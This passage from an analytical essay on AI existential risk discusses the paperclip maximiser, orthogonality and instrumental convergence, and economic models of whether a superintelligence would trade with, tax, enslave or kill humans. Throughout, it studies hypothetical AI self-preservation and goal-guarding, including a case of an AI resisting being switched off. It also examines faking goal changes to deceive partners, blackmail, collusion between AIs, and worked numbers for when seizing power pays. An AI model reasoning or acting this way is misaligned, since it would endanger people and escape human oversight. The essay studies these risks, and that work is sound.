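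Models' stated reasons might show how they understand a game, but are uncertain evidence of why they acted as they did. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a model's private notes may justify a choice rather than cause it. In their experiment, GPT-4.1-mini almost never wrote about withholding information, yet its group completed the fewest tasks. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o, to sort the players' reasons into categories.

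The retraining of Mistral-7B is stronger evidence because Liu and colleagues changed the model's reasoning and found that its choices changed too. Fish and colleagues had done the same with the notes of price-setting models. Asking for reasons may affect the result, so De Melo and colleagues collected explanations in separate games and left them out of the main comparison.

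## The paperclip maximiser: intelligence and harmful goals

Experiments with language models leave it unclear what the models want, or whether they want anything. The best-known thought experiment about dangerous AI, the *paperclip maximiser*, avoids this problem by imagining a machine whose only goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, retells the usual version, in which the machine becomes superintelligent and turns the whole world, including every human being, into paperclips.

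The paperclip maximiser has no ill will towards anyone. In the money-burning example, α measured how much Ann valued each pound that Bob lost. The paperclip maximiser has an α of 0, so it would not give up a single paperclip either to hurt a person or to spare one. Häggström makes a similar point about an AI that cares only about winning games of Go. It would be indifferent to killing everybody if that left its number of wins unchanged.

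In practice the number of paperclips would probably change, because people can switch the AI off and they use land, energy and metal it could use. It would then kill them for the sake of its goal, which is predation by an agent indifferent to its victims. Proving that malice is unintelligent would not make such an AI any safer. The AI would destroy nearly everything of value by human standards, yet it may have wasted nothing by its own. To show otherwise, a critic would have to show that it could have had more paperclips by leaving people alone, which depends on what they could offer it in trade.

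### Any goal, but similar means

Bostrom (2012) set out the two ideas behind the story in *The Superintelligent Will*. Both rely on a distinction between *final goals*, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and *instrumental goals*, which it pursues because they help it achieve other goals.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis claims that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, which is close to the definition used here. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also notes that a combination that is possible in principle can still be very hard to build.

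Someone might object that an intelligent agent would form correct beliefs about what is good, and these would change what it wants. David Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot move anybody to act. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume being right, because even if beliefs can motivate, a strong enough desire could outweigh them.

Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom doesn't take a side, but says the man could still be excellent at working out how to achieve his goals. For example, the man might be very good at scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays.

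The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same instrumental goals. An AI built to make paperclips and one built to calculate the digits of pi can both achieve more if they keep running, become more capable and acquire resources. Both also have a reason to protect their final goals from change, since an AI that no longer has the goal of making paperclips will probably make fewer of them. Bostrom thinks preserving its goals may matter more to a software agent than survival. For example, a paperclip maximiser could accept deletion if a copy with the same goal kept running.

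A more intelligent agent is more dangerous to anyone in its way because it is more likely to notice which instrumental goals would help it. But the argument that an agent will try to preserve itself applies only if its goals extend into the future. An AI whose only goal is to finish today's task has little reason to protect itself next year.

### Armstrong's case for the thesis

Stuart Armstrong begins *General Purpose Intelligence* by noting that intelligence does not seem to have given scientists similar morals. Darwin was humanitarian, Newton was vindictive, and a few scientists did great evil. Armstrong admits that the orthogonality thesis is false taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence and others are too complicated for any agent to use. He argues in three steps for a narrower version, that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any other final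 goal.

He starts with agents that could exist in theory. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, maximises whatever reward signal it receives as well as possible. No real computer could run AIXI, but something with its abilities could design a more modest agent for our world and give it any goal. If high intelligence were incompatible with some goal, even a human society with huge resources and a million years could never build an efficient agent with that goal.

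Armstrong next considers AI systems with roughly human abilities. If we can build them, we can presumably give them any goal that some human has had. A designer could go further by combining two programs in one AI and having the first threaten to erase the second unless it pursued a chosen goal. He also describes an "anti-agent", whose only goal is to thwart the plans of one particular agent, even after that agent is dead. This would be malice in the strict sense, like Ann wanting Bob to lose without caring about her own money.

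The last step concerns superintelligence. Suppose somebody builds an *Oracle*, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about what would happen if we took a given action. We could connect it to a human-level AI whose goal is to make paperclips. That AI would ask the Oracle which of its options leads to the most paperclips and choose that one, so the pair would act as a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. Anyone who denies that such a system is possible has to deny that the Oracle could be built.

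This is his best argument, because it takes the intelligence and the goal from different machines. Its weak point is that it assumes an Oracle could answer every question without any goals of its own influencing the answers. Armstrong claims only to have made the thesis more likely for AI systems that people could actually build, not to have proved it. In the opening note of an earlier draft, *General purpose intelligence*, he says the paper succeeds if it makes people who expect a clever AI to find the right morality argue for that view instead of assuming it.

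### Possible minds and likely ones

These arguments show what kinds of minds could exist. People often use them to support two much stronger claims. One is that the AI systems we build have a substantial chance of being harmful. The other is that intelligence and goals are unrelated in those systems, so that a superintelligence's goals would be like a random draw from all possible goals. Hardly any possible goals leave room for humans, so if the second claim were true, disaster would be almost certain.

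The word "orthogonal" encourages this confusion because many people take it to mean "uncorrelated". Armstrong adds to it when he writes that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals, which could mean that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, or that all of them are about equally likely. The first doesn't imply the second, just as we can't predict how many poisonings will happen from the fact that a skilled chemist could make almost any poison.

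The AI systems we build may have better goals than randomly chosen ones. Most developers don't want to destroy the world, and they choose their training methods accordingly. The easiest way to build a capable AI may be to imitate human minds, which would give it some human motives. An AI may also need to acquire some social feeling of its own to predict how people will behave towards each other. However, Bostrom argues that a simple goal such as counting grains of sand would be easier to give an AI than human values would. He wrote that before developers began training large language models on human writing, and his claim is less obviously true of those models.

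In Affonso's comparison of 25 models, greater capability did not make all of them more cooperative. But much of the variation was associated with which developer made the model, which would be odd if models' dispositions were random.

Evidence on how training shapes goals is more useful here than arguments about possible minds. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung points to *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns to maximise a reward that its developers define. Developers can train a system to maximise almost any reward, including the score in a video game. Some game-playing systems have become skilful at collecting rewards in ways that nobody wanted, such as moving in circles endlessly instead of playing the game as intended.

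Dung accepts that this evidence has limits. Training may fail if rewards come too rarely, and nobody knows whether a system could learn the full range of real-world skills whatever it was rewarded for. If it couldn't, a superintelligence trained this way would be unable to have some goals.

The weaker form of the thesis still refutes the claim that intelligence guarantees good goals, because that claim is false if even one highly intelligent agent could have bad goals. The weaker form does not show that bad goals are likely.

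### Learning what is good

The most ambitious reply to the orthogonality thesis relies on *moral realism*, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks of them. A superintelligence would know a lot of mathematics, which nobody learns by looking at the world, so perhaps it could work out moral truths too. Humans may already have done something similar, by reasoning our way out of acting on some of the desires that evolution gave us because they helped our ancestors to have children. On this view, Parfit's man would start to care about pain on future Tuesdays if he thought clearly enough.

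The computer scientist Scott Aaronson adds that a paperclip maximiser would have to master human moral philosophy to deceive people. He accepts that it might never question its own goal in light of what it had learned, but he denies that this is obvious.

Häggström points out that the argument depends on three claims: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that knows them will act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that it holds but cannot rule it out, so he treats the possibility as lowering the risk from AI without removing it.

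Moral realism and moral internalism are each fairly popular among specialists. Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers who work on the nature of morality, in which 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards *moral internalism*, which in a strong form says that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it. If the same people answered both questions, between 7 and 41 per cent hold both views. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably not near the top of that range.

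Dung argues that even if both views are correct, a superintelligence would not necessarily be moral. A professor could write excellent papers on ethics and give good moral advice, but feel no inclination to follow it. Strict internalists accept that such people can exist, but deny that the professor sincerely judges anything to be wrong. Similarly, an AI could say that killing is wrong and then turn everybody into paperclips, though internalists would say its statement was not a sincere moral judgement.

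A realist could answer that such an AI lacks an important piece of knowledge and is therefore not perfectly intelligent. That may be true in a broader sense of "intelligent". But the AI would make just as many paperclips without that knowledge, so it would be no less skilled at achieving its goal.

Even an AI that followed objective morality could be bad for humans. Häggström discusses the possibility that objective morality requires creating as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence would then have a moral reason to rearrange all matter, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. It would kill people out of benevolence, so showing that malice is unintelligent would not rule out this outcome. In a later book, Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the AI converts almost the whole accessible universe but leaves a reserve, such as the Milky Way, for us.

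### Thinking again about one's goals

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the standard case for AI risk uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control refers to *general intelligence*, a human-like range of abilities at a much higher level, while the claim that any intelligence can go with any goal refers to *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to reach whatever goal one has. Humans can examine their goals and change those they find inadequate. A being that surpassed humans in general intelligence should be able to do this too, so it would not have to keep maximising paperclips.

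People who worry about AI suppose that the Go-playing AI could work out that being switched off would stop it from winning, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it could not also realise that killing everyone is bad.

Häggström answers that the AI could certainly consider the idea but need not accept it. Intelligence should make an agent less likely to accept false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. The claim that killing everyone is bad is false if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins" and the number of wins stays the same. If "bad" means "causes more suffering", the AI may agree but have no reason to care.

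The same reasoning explains why the AI would seldom change its final goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers protecting ecosystems instead. It expects to make a million paperclips if it keeps its goal and a thousand if it switches. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips, so even sound reflection gives it no reason to switch.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why an intelligent machine could not rise above this narrow standard. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal had never really been to maximise paperclips. The goal must have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim. He admits that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a fixed final goal, which the Moral Realism Tall Order would rule out.

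Humans do seem to change their final goals, however, and both sides have to account for this. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't reason themselves out of. Or humans and AI systems may differ in this respect. Reflection could matter a lot for an AI with no settled final goal, although the AI might settle on a bad goal as easily as a good one.

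The philosopher Peter Railton offers a better objection, which Dung also discusses. He suspects that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to other features of the world depend on each other, and he cites evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, developers who removed an AI's moral sense would also damage its general intelligence. Dung replies that understanding morality is different from being motivated by it. That distinction supports the claim that an intelligent AI could be immoral, but Railton's argument is mainly about how AI systems would normally turn out. We would have to test his argument on real systems, and success on an ethics exam would not settle it.

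Müller and Cannon themselves accept that an AI with purely instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Would such an AI contradict itself?

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, objects to a related kind of story, in which programmers tell an AI to make people happy and it decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. The programmers protest that they meant nothing of the sort, but the AI carries on. Loosemore finds this incoherent because the AI would have to treat its own conclusion as infallible, while a superintelligence would know that its reasoning can go wrong and that their protests are evidence that it has.

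Bill Hibbard made a similar objection to a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the story, an AI relies on a network trained to recognise smiling human faces, and fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard asked how an AI could be clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. Yudkowsky replied that people who say this imagine a sensible spirit inside the machine, which reads the code and corrects the programmers' mistakes. He argued that the AI has only the code, including any code that makes it check what the programmers meant.

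Loosemore is right about an AI whose goal is to do what its makers intended. If it ignores their protests, it is bad at pursuing its own goal, and a more intelligent version would listen. Here, more intelligence would prevent harm. But an AI could know exactly what its makers intended and have a different goal. The paperclip maximiser can know that its makers are disappointed and not care, without making any mistake about paperclips.

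The objection therefore depends on which goal the AI has. Loosemore expects a safer design to come from systems that balance many weak constraints at once instead of obeying one explicit rule. He jokes that about seven billion such systems already exist, meaning human beings, but humans have fought many wars.

### Changing goals to get a better deal

Bostrom allows several exceptions to the rule that an agent will protect its final goals. One is that an AI may find that others would treat it better if it had different goals, which offers some hope to people who think intelligence leads to cooperation.

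Suppose a paperclip maximiser can make 100 tonnes of paperclips alone, or 150 with Alice's help. Alice wants to be paid afterwards, which would leave the maximiser with 130 tonnes. Once she has helped, it would rather keep all 150 than pay her. Alice foresees this and refuses to help, so it makes only 100.

Suppose the AI can rewrite its goals so that breaking a promise is as bad for it as losing 30 tonnes. Cheating Alice would then be worth only 120 tonnes to it, while paying her would leave it with 130, so it would pay. If she can see that the change is real, she helps, and the AI ends up with 130 tonnes instead of 100. Partly giving up its original goal has helped it achieve more of that goal. This solves the villages' commitment problem without a court to enforce the promise.

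Häggström gives a more dramatic example. A powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures a paperclip maximiser and reads its code. The AI offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise, if the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. The maximiser works out that changing its goal will lead to more paperclips, so it agrees.

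Häggström refers to a longer list of such cases that he compiled with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy in 2020. A more intelligent AI should understand bargaining better, so under their proposal its final goals would partly depend on its intelligence. AI systems might also adopt some of each other's goals to form lasting alliances. If many evenly matched systems had to compete to survive, each might give up nearly all of its original goals to attract allies.

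However, the proposal gives an AI a reason to change its goals only if other agents can affect it and can see what it wants. An AI far more powerful than everyone else would gain little by changing. It would do even better if it could fake a change and keep its old goals, so its partners would need proof that is hard to forge. Intelligence would help both the partners checking that proof and an AI trying to forge it.

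Rewriting its own goals also makes an AI system's threats more credible. Suppose two systems have to divide 100 units of metal and get nothing if they cannot agree. Normally they would take 50 each. If one visibly rewrites its goals so that it would rather have nothing than accept less than 80, the other's best option is to take the remaining 20. If both rewrite their goals this way, neither gets anything.

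An AI gains 30 units by making the change if the other AI stays flexible. If the other has already changed, the first loses the 20 units it could have had by giving in. The change is therefore worth making as long as the chance that the other has changed is below 60 per cent. This is the same problem of incompatible commitments, except that each side commits by altering what it wants instead of throwing away a steering wheel.

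An AI could also make itself want revenge, so that others would believe its threats to retaliate. It would then have acquired malice in the strict sense in order to make more paperclips. If the threats worked, this would be an intelligent choice by the standard of its original goal. Potential victims could protect themselves by making themselves hate giving in to blackmail, as long as blackmailers knew about it. But hard bargaining and blackmail are difficult to tell apart, so an AI that refused every threat might also refuse some reasonable deals.

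## A superintelligent AI that could trade with humans or take from them

A paperclip maximiser would let people live if trading with them brought it more paperclips than killing them. Economics offers a well-known reason to think that even a superintelligence could gain from such trade. Suppose an AI can make 100 computer chips or 10 meals in an hour, while a human can make one chip or one meal. The AI is better at both jobs. But each meal it makes costs it 10 chips that it could have made in the same time, while a meal costs the human only 1. If the AI buys a meal for 5 chips, it saves 5 chips and the human gains 4. (The meals stand for anything the AI wants and would rather not make itself.)

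The human has a *comparative advantage* in meals, meaning that he gives up fewer chips to make one than the AI does. Both sides gain if the AI gives him between 1 and 10 chips for each meal. That would still be true if the AI did both jobs a thousand times faster, because it would still give up 10 chips to make a meal.

According to *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), J. Storrs Hall suggested in 2007 that powerful AI systems would behave ethically to benefit from this kind of trade. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, Hall also claims that humans have become morally better by becoming smarter, and that AI systems will go further. The argument from trade doesn't need that claim, because it would apply even to an AI with no morals.

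### What the AI could do with the human's resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an AI will trade only as long as trade brings it more than taking things by force. Under comparative advantage, both sides do better by trading than by leaving each other alone, but a powerful AI also has the option of using force.

The human who cooks one meal an hour also uses land, water and energy. Suppose the AI could use these resources to make 8 extra chips an hour. At a price of 5 chips a meal, trading with him saves it 5 chips an hour, which is less than the 8 it would gain by removing him.

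He could try to stay alive by charging less. At 1.5 chips a meal, the AI would save 8.5 chips by trading, so it would let him live. But if his resources could produce more than 10 chips an hour, the AI would kill him even if he gave his meals away. It would lose nothing it values by doing so. His death would be a terrible loss by human standards, but the AI would not have missed a better deal.

An AI can gain much more by taking from humans than by trading with them. In an example from *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a human needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while the AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the AI trades two hamburgers for a video, it uses 10 joules instead of 20, and both sides gain. But if it took the 10,000 joules the human needs to make that video, it could make 500 videos itself.

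Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that the human can live on what he earns. An article on Econlib cites a model by Restrepo (2025) in which wages converge to the cost of the computing power needed to replicate human skills. If the AI in the first example learned to make a meal for 2 chips, nobody could charge it more than 2. A human who needed 3 chips an hour to live would starve, even though each sale still left both sides better off than no sale. According to the article, the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024, but computing probably won't keep getting cheaper without limit, because physical limits may be close.

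History gives some reason for caution too. European colonists traded extensively with Native Americans, and they also took most of their land.

### Would an indifferent AI leave us alone?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a mathematical model to work out when an AI would interfere with humans. Their model divides the universe into separate regions, and humans live in one of them. The AI uses resources to act in each region and may gain more by doing so. It scores each region's final state and chooses the plan with the highest total score. If the AI is indifferent to the humans' region, it gives that region the same score whatever happens there.

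Suppose the agent can take resources from the humans' region and recover everything it used to get them, as when solar panels generate at least as much energy as it took to build them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if those resources would let the agent score higher elsewhere than it otherwise could, all of its best plans use the humans' region. Even if the agent cares a little about the region, it will still interfere if it gains more elsewhere than it could possibly lose there.

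They illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a string of 0s and 1s. The agent can destroy a digit to get a unit of energy, or spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If the humans' region has four digits and there are four 0s elsewhere, the agent can destroy all four digits and use the energy to turn those 0s into 1s.

The theorem is weaker than the toy example suggests, because "using" a region can mean trading profitably with the people in it. In the example, the agent destroys the humans' region because the humans have nothing to offer it and can't fight back. So we can infer from the theorem that a powerful AI would be unlikely to ignore us, but not whether it would trade with us or take from us.

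Benson-Tilsen and Soares give a separate argument that an AI would gain by taking resources from humans. Sunlight brings about 10 million joules a day to each square metre of land, and the living things on an average square metre hold roughly 100 million more. An AI could collect this energy as well as the far larger amount in space, which people often cite as a reason it would leave Earth alone. Earth would therefore be safe only if stripping it used more resources than it yielded. They accept that an AI might find cooperation the easiest way to get resources as long as it was not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

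In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default*, Tarsney (2025) mathematically analyses the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. He concludes that it contains some truth but may be of limited use for prediction. To predict how an AI would treat humans, we would need to know what it wants, what it can do and what we could do in return.

### Four situations in Thompson's model

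The economist Henry Thompson examines how an AI's situation would affect its choice between trading and taking. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, imagines a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight and wants to make paperclips. It needs zinc, which humans own. He analyses four situations:

| Situation | What humans can do | What a sufficiently patient AI does |
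|---|---|---|
| Humans can punish the AI | Take back stolen zinc and impose a penalty | Trades, if punishing is worth the cost to humans |
| Several AIs have their own territories | Move to a rival's territory | Takes only part of the zinc |
| One AI controls everything | Produce less if it takes too much | Taxes humans |
| The AI has only one chance to take zinc | Produce only what they need themselves | Pays for zinc in advance |

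In the first situation, the AI prefers stealing to paying, but prefers paying to being punished for stealing. Whether it steals depends on whether humans would punish it. If humans lose 8 from a theft and would lose 3 by punishing it, they will punish it. If they lose only 2 from the theft, they won't, and an AI that knows this will steal. Thompson compares this to societies that tolerate some crime because preventing all of it would be too expensive.

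The other situations assume that humans cannot punish the AI. If several equally strong AIs control different territories, people can move some of their zinc production away from any AI that takes too much, which gives each AI a reason to limit its demands. But the AIs could agree to make the same demands everywhere, and Thompson recognises that humans would then gain nothing by moving production. The experiments with price-setting models give some reason to worry about such collusion.

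If one AI controls everything, humans have nowhere to go, but they will produce less after it has taken everything they have. Let *S* be what the AI gets in the first round by taking everything, *s* what it can take in each later round, and *T* what it gets in every round by taxing. Taxing is at least as good as taking everything if

*T* / (1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s* / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives *T* ≥ *S* − δ(*S* − *s*), or

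δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

For example, suppose the AI can take 10 units of zinc now and 2 in every later round, or tax humans 6 units in every round. With *S* = 10, *s* = 2 and *T* = 6, the condition is 8δ ≥ 4, so the AI taxes if δ is at least 0.5, the same threshold Ann and Bob needed under grim trigger. The same formula applies when an AI with rivals chooses between taking everything at once and taking less so that people stay.

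Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. He predicts that a dominant AI would be a "rational autocrat" instead of a destroyer. It might limit its own power to encourage people to produce more. If humans made 12 units and the AI took half, it would get 6. If it guaranteed to take only 40 per cent, and this encouraged them to make 16, it would get 6.4. But nobody could force a dominant AI to keep such a guarantee, so it would have to find a way to bind itself.

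This safety is limited, because a selfish AI in this model has reasons to avoid pointless cruelty but not to avoid predation. Thompson assumes that even the 2 units the AI can take from people who have lost everything are worth more to it than trading fairly, so a dominant AI never trades. He also accepts that the AI might enslave humans. A patient owner would give its slaves food, healthcare and education if this made them more productive, and would avoid torture that reduced their output.

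### Selling what doesn't exist yet

Thompson's final situation differs because the AI has only one chance to take zinc and doesn't care how much humans will make afterwards. If humans have produced a lot, it will take everything. They can prevent this by producing only what they need to live, which leaves almost nothing worth taking. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay them in advance to make it.

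He borrows the idea from work by Peter Leeson on bandits and traders in precolonial west central Africa. Suppose the AI gets 8 from buying zinc and 6 from ignoring humans and doing something else. It has to wait for the zinc, so buying it is worth 8 multiplied by a discount factor for the delay. The AI will pay in advance if this discount factor is at least 0.75. Humans have a reason to deliver the zinc, because otherwise the AI will take what little they have.

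In the model, humans do better in this situation than under a dominant AI that taxes them, because they receive the full market price. But the model doesn't let the AI take back its payment once the zinc exists. A much stronger buyer could do that unless the humans had already used up the payment. The plan also requires everyone to refuse to produce a surplus. A person who needs money today may produce one anyway, especially if the AI can offer protection to anyone who does.

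Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is impatient. This follows from his assumptions, one of which is that human output remains worth having.

### When patience is no protection

The following numbers don't come from Thompson. They test what happens in his third situation if the AI can replace humans. Suppose it can seize 10 units of zinc, pay 20 to build machines, and then get 9 units from the machines in every later round. This is better than taxing humans if

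10 − 20 + 9δ / (1 − δ) > 6 / (1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ gives −10 + 19δ > 6, or δ > 16/19, which is about 0.84.

The table shows the total value of each plan to AIs with different discount factors.

| Discount factor | Take everything, leave humans | Tax humans | Replace humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11.3 | 10 | −4 |
| 0.7 | 14.7 | 20 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 28 | 60 | 71 |

An impatient AI robs people, a moderately patient one taxes them, and a very patient one gets rid of them. Building the machines is an investment, and patience makes investments more attractive. Thompson argues that an AI would be patient because it has no natural lifespan, but here that patience is a reason to worry. Similarly, in Fearon's account of preventive war, the states that care most about the future are the most likely to attack.

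Thompson argues that a superintelligence might still want human workers because it could have better uses for its computing power, such as designing spacecraft, and would leave simpler jobs to humans. This would matter if the AI had to do those jobs itself, but simple machines could do them instead. The 9 units in the example are what the machines would produce after subtracting everything used to run them, including any attention the AI had to give them.

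The AI's choice depends mainly on how much the machines produce compared with what humans pay in tax. If the machines brought in less than 6 units a round, the AI would never replace humans, however patient it was. Humans could also save themselves by paying 9 in tax, if they could survive and keep working on what was left. More capable AI would probably raise the machines' output and reduce the resources needed to build them, while humans would need as much food as before. So in this case, more intelligence could change the AI's best choice from taxing people to killing them.

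### The promise of endless cooperation

A participant in a 2010 forum discussion argued that an AI above a certain level of intelligence would need empathy because the consequences of lacking it would be too severe. He said an AI that turned against humans would give up a positive-sum game that could last forever in return for a modest gain now. He added that more intelligent animals tend to care more about the future.

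Another participant asked him how much empathy he had for an *E. coli* bacterium. He replied that he had none, because he couldn't play positive-sum games with it. His critics thought a superintelligence might see humans the same way. If it needed humans, it could make some, or make something more efficient that didn't complain or rebel.

The argument for endless cooperation wrongly compares endless gains from trade with a single gain from taking. Taking can also bring endless gains. In the chip example, the AI can save 5 chips an hour forever by trading, or take the human's resources and make 8 extra chips an hour forever. Taking is better at any discount factor.

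Other participants discussed two assumptions behind comparative advantage. The first is that the gain from a deal is larger than what is lost in making it. A very fast AI might lose more by waiting for slow humans to answer than it would save by trading with them. The second is that you can't turn your trading partner into a better one. Humans can rarely do this to each other, so economists can usually ignore the possibility, but a superintelligence might be able to make a better trading partner out of the material in a human body.

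The participant who defended cooperation gave one answer that avoids these problems. He suggested that an AI might commit to treating weaker agents well so that stronger ones would treat it well. That would give it a reason to spare people who had nothing to sell. But the stronger agents would have to exist, find out how the AI had treated weaker ones, and care about that treatment.

### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

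A forum essay argues that an AI with different goals from ours would probably cooperate with us, avoid us or ignore us. It bases this on the natural world, which some people think gives better evidence about power than imaginary markets do. Strong species often live alongside weak ones without destroying them. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, perhaps because the wolves keep other predators away. Humans could kill many of the world's bees but protect them because they pollinate crops. We mostly avoid jellyfish and rarely think about plankton.

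According to the essay, a more capable AI would find it easier to destroy humanity, but also easier to cooperate with us or stay out of our way, so there is no reason to expect destruction to become more likely. The essay suggests that the only reason we don't trade with ants is that we can't talk to them. If we could, we might pay them to work in narrow spaces.

This is a useful reminder that being able to destroy something is not a reason to do it. But counting peaceful relationships between living species leaves out the species humans have wiped out. Plankton are also a poor model for people who hope to be ignored, because plankton don't live on land we want to build on. The essay itself admits that indifferent humans have harmed many rainforest species without intending to, and that some AI goals would ruin us in the same way.

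Greater capability also doesn't make every option easier by the same amount. People kept horses for transport until they built something better, even though the horses had not become worse at the job. If future robots could pollinate crops more cheaply than bees, farmers would no longer have pollination as a reason to protect bees.

Chance also plays a part, because some of the goals an AI might have would require a lot of land and energy and others very little. An AI with the goal of playing Go perfectly might use only a small computer, or it might try to turn the planet into a bigger computer. Animals are a poor guide to which is more likely, because no animal has needs that grow without limit.

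Another optimistic argument comes from the computer tournaments in which taking turns beat hoarding. Some people expect AI systems to hoard resources, and the tournaments' organiser challenged them to write a hoarding strategy that could win. But hoarding can be the better strategy when the players are unequal, as in the example of the Pharaoh. Suppose two players can share a well by taking turns, so that each gets an average of 5 buckets a day, and that neither gets any if they fight over it. Hoarding would be foolish for either player. If one could drive the other away by giving up 1 of the 10 daily buckets, it would get 9 by hoarding.

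A critic also objected that failing to find a harmful strategy in a simple game does not rule one out. A superintelligence might win by doing something the rules of the game left out. The organiser himself did not think turn-taking was entirely safe for humans. The winning strategy was too complicated to use without a computer, so people would have to let computers tell them what to do, and those who refused might not survive.

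### How much would killing everyone gain?

Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us* argues that an AI completely indifferent to humans would kill them all. It could burn the plants, animals and people on Earth for energy. Even if it left humans alone, they would freeze when it took the sun apart or surrounded it with solar collectors. The AI would also have a reason to prevent humans from building a second superintelligence that might compete with it.

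Soares answers the comparison with farm animals by arguing that cows survive because we don't yet know how to turn their parts into something more useful to us than cows. Many of today's horses survive because some people like them. An AI that liked humans might keep us for the same reason, but Soares thinks we don't know how to make an AI care about us even slightly.

A commenter named Paul agrees that an AI takeover could kill billions of people, but puts the chance nearer 50 per cent than 99. He guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's total resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. Keeping Earth liveable might delay the AI's expansion into space by about a month, and the energy in living things would be insignificant compared with what it could get elsewhere.

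If Paul is right, an AI would spare humans if it were willing to give up more than a billionth of its resources to keep them alive. People already spend more than that share of their resources on aims most of them hardly care about. Paul calculates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about 100 dollars a year. But an equally small preference for our deaths would be enough to make the AI kill us. He thinks minds tend to develop messy preferences, so it would be hard to be confident that an AI had no feelings at all about the civilisation that made it.

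Even if his estimate is right, the argument from trade still fails, because a very small fraction can be a very large amount. If the AI could eventually make 10³⁰ paperclips, a billionth of that would be 10²¹. An AI that cared only about paperclips would compare those 10²¹ with the number humans could help it make, regardless of the total it expected to have.

Humans might also be able to offer a reward for kindness. Paul suggests that in futures where people keep control of AI, they could run simulations in which an AI believes it has defeated humanity, and reward it if it behaves kindly. An AI that had really won might then wonder whether it was in one of these simulations. Suppose sparing humans would use up a billionth of its resources, and the reward would be worth a thousandth of them. Sparing humans would be worthwhile if the AI thought there was more than a one-in-a-million chance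 that it was in a simulation.

This works only if the AI takes the possibility seriously and some humans keep control and honour the bargain. Soares finds arguments of this kind relatively implausible but doesn't claim to have refuted them. He stresses that his post is about an AI that doesn't care about us at all, and warns that one that cared a little might not preserve us as we are. Humans who wanted to protect nature might still change wild animals so that they suffered less, and an AI might similarly replace us with a version of humanity that it preferred.

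The two disagree less about the danger than this suggests. Paul thinks complete indifference is a less likely cause of our deaths than three others. A weak AI might kill many people to win a conflict with humans. An AI might have preferences incompatible with our survival, such as wanting to turn Earth into a giant data centre or simply disliking us. And AI systems might fight each other.

Paul considers a conflict between AI systems the most likely cause. If they all waited a month, they might lose almost nothing. But an AI that waited alone could lose most of its share to a rival that didn't, so none of them could safely wait in order to keep Earth liveable. This would be another social dilemma, with humans as the victims. It also complicates Thompson's argument that rival AIs would protect us. Rivals may treat people well if they are competing for human workers, but not if they are racing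 for resources and people are in the way.

Soares thinks a single AI might gain a decisive advantage too quickly for a long conflict of this kind to develop. If so, the race would be less dangerous, but humans would have no rival AI to turn to.

### Giving AI systems something to lose

If an AI's choice depends on what it can get peacefully, humans could try to make peace more attractive. This is why Goldstein proposed letting AI systems own property and make contracts, which he has also defended with Peter Salib. Matthew Barnett has made a similar case. Today, an AI system's owner can keep everything the system produces and shut it down at any time. An AI with its own goals would therefore have little to lose by trying to seize power.

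Giving an AI property rights could make it less likely to attack humans. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI can try to seize resources worth 100, and the attempt would use up 10. If it expects only 5 from obeying humans, it should try whenever its chance of success is above 15 per cent. If it could own property and expected to earn 40, it should try only if its chance was above 50 per cent. An AI with a 30 per cent chance would therefore attack only if it lacked these rights, and more intelligence would help it understand why that was the better choice for it.

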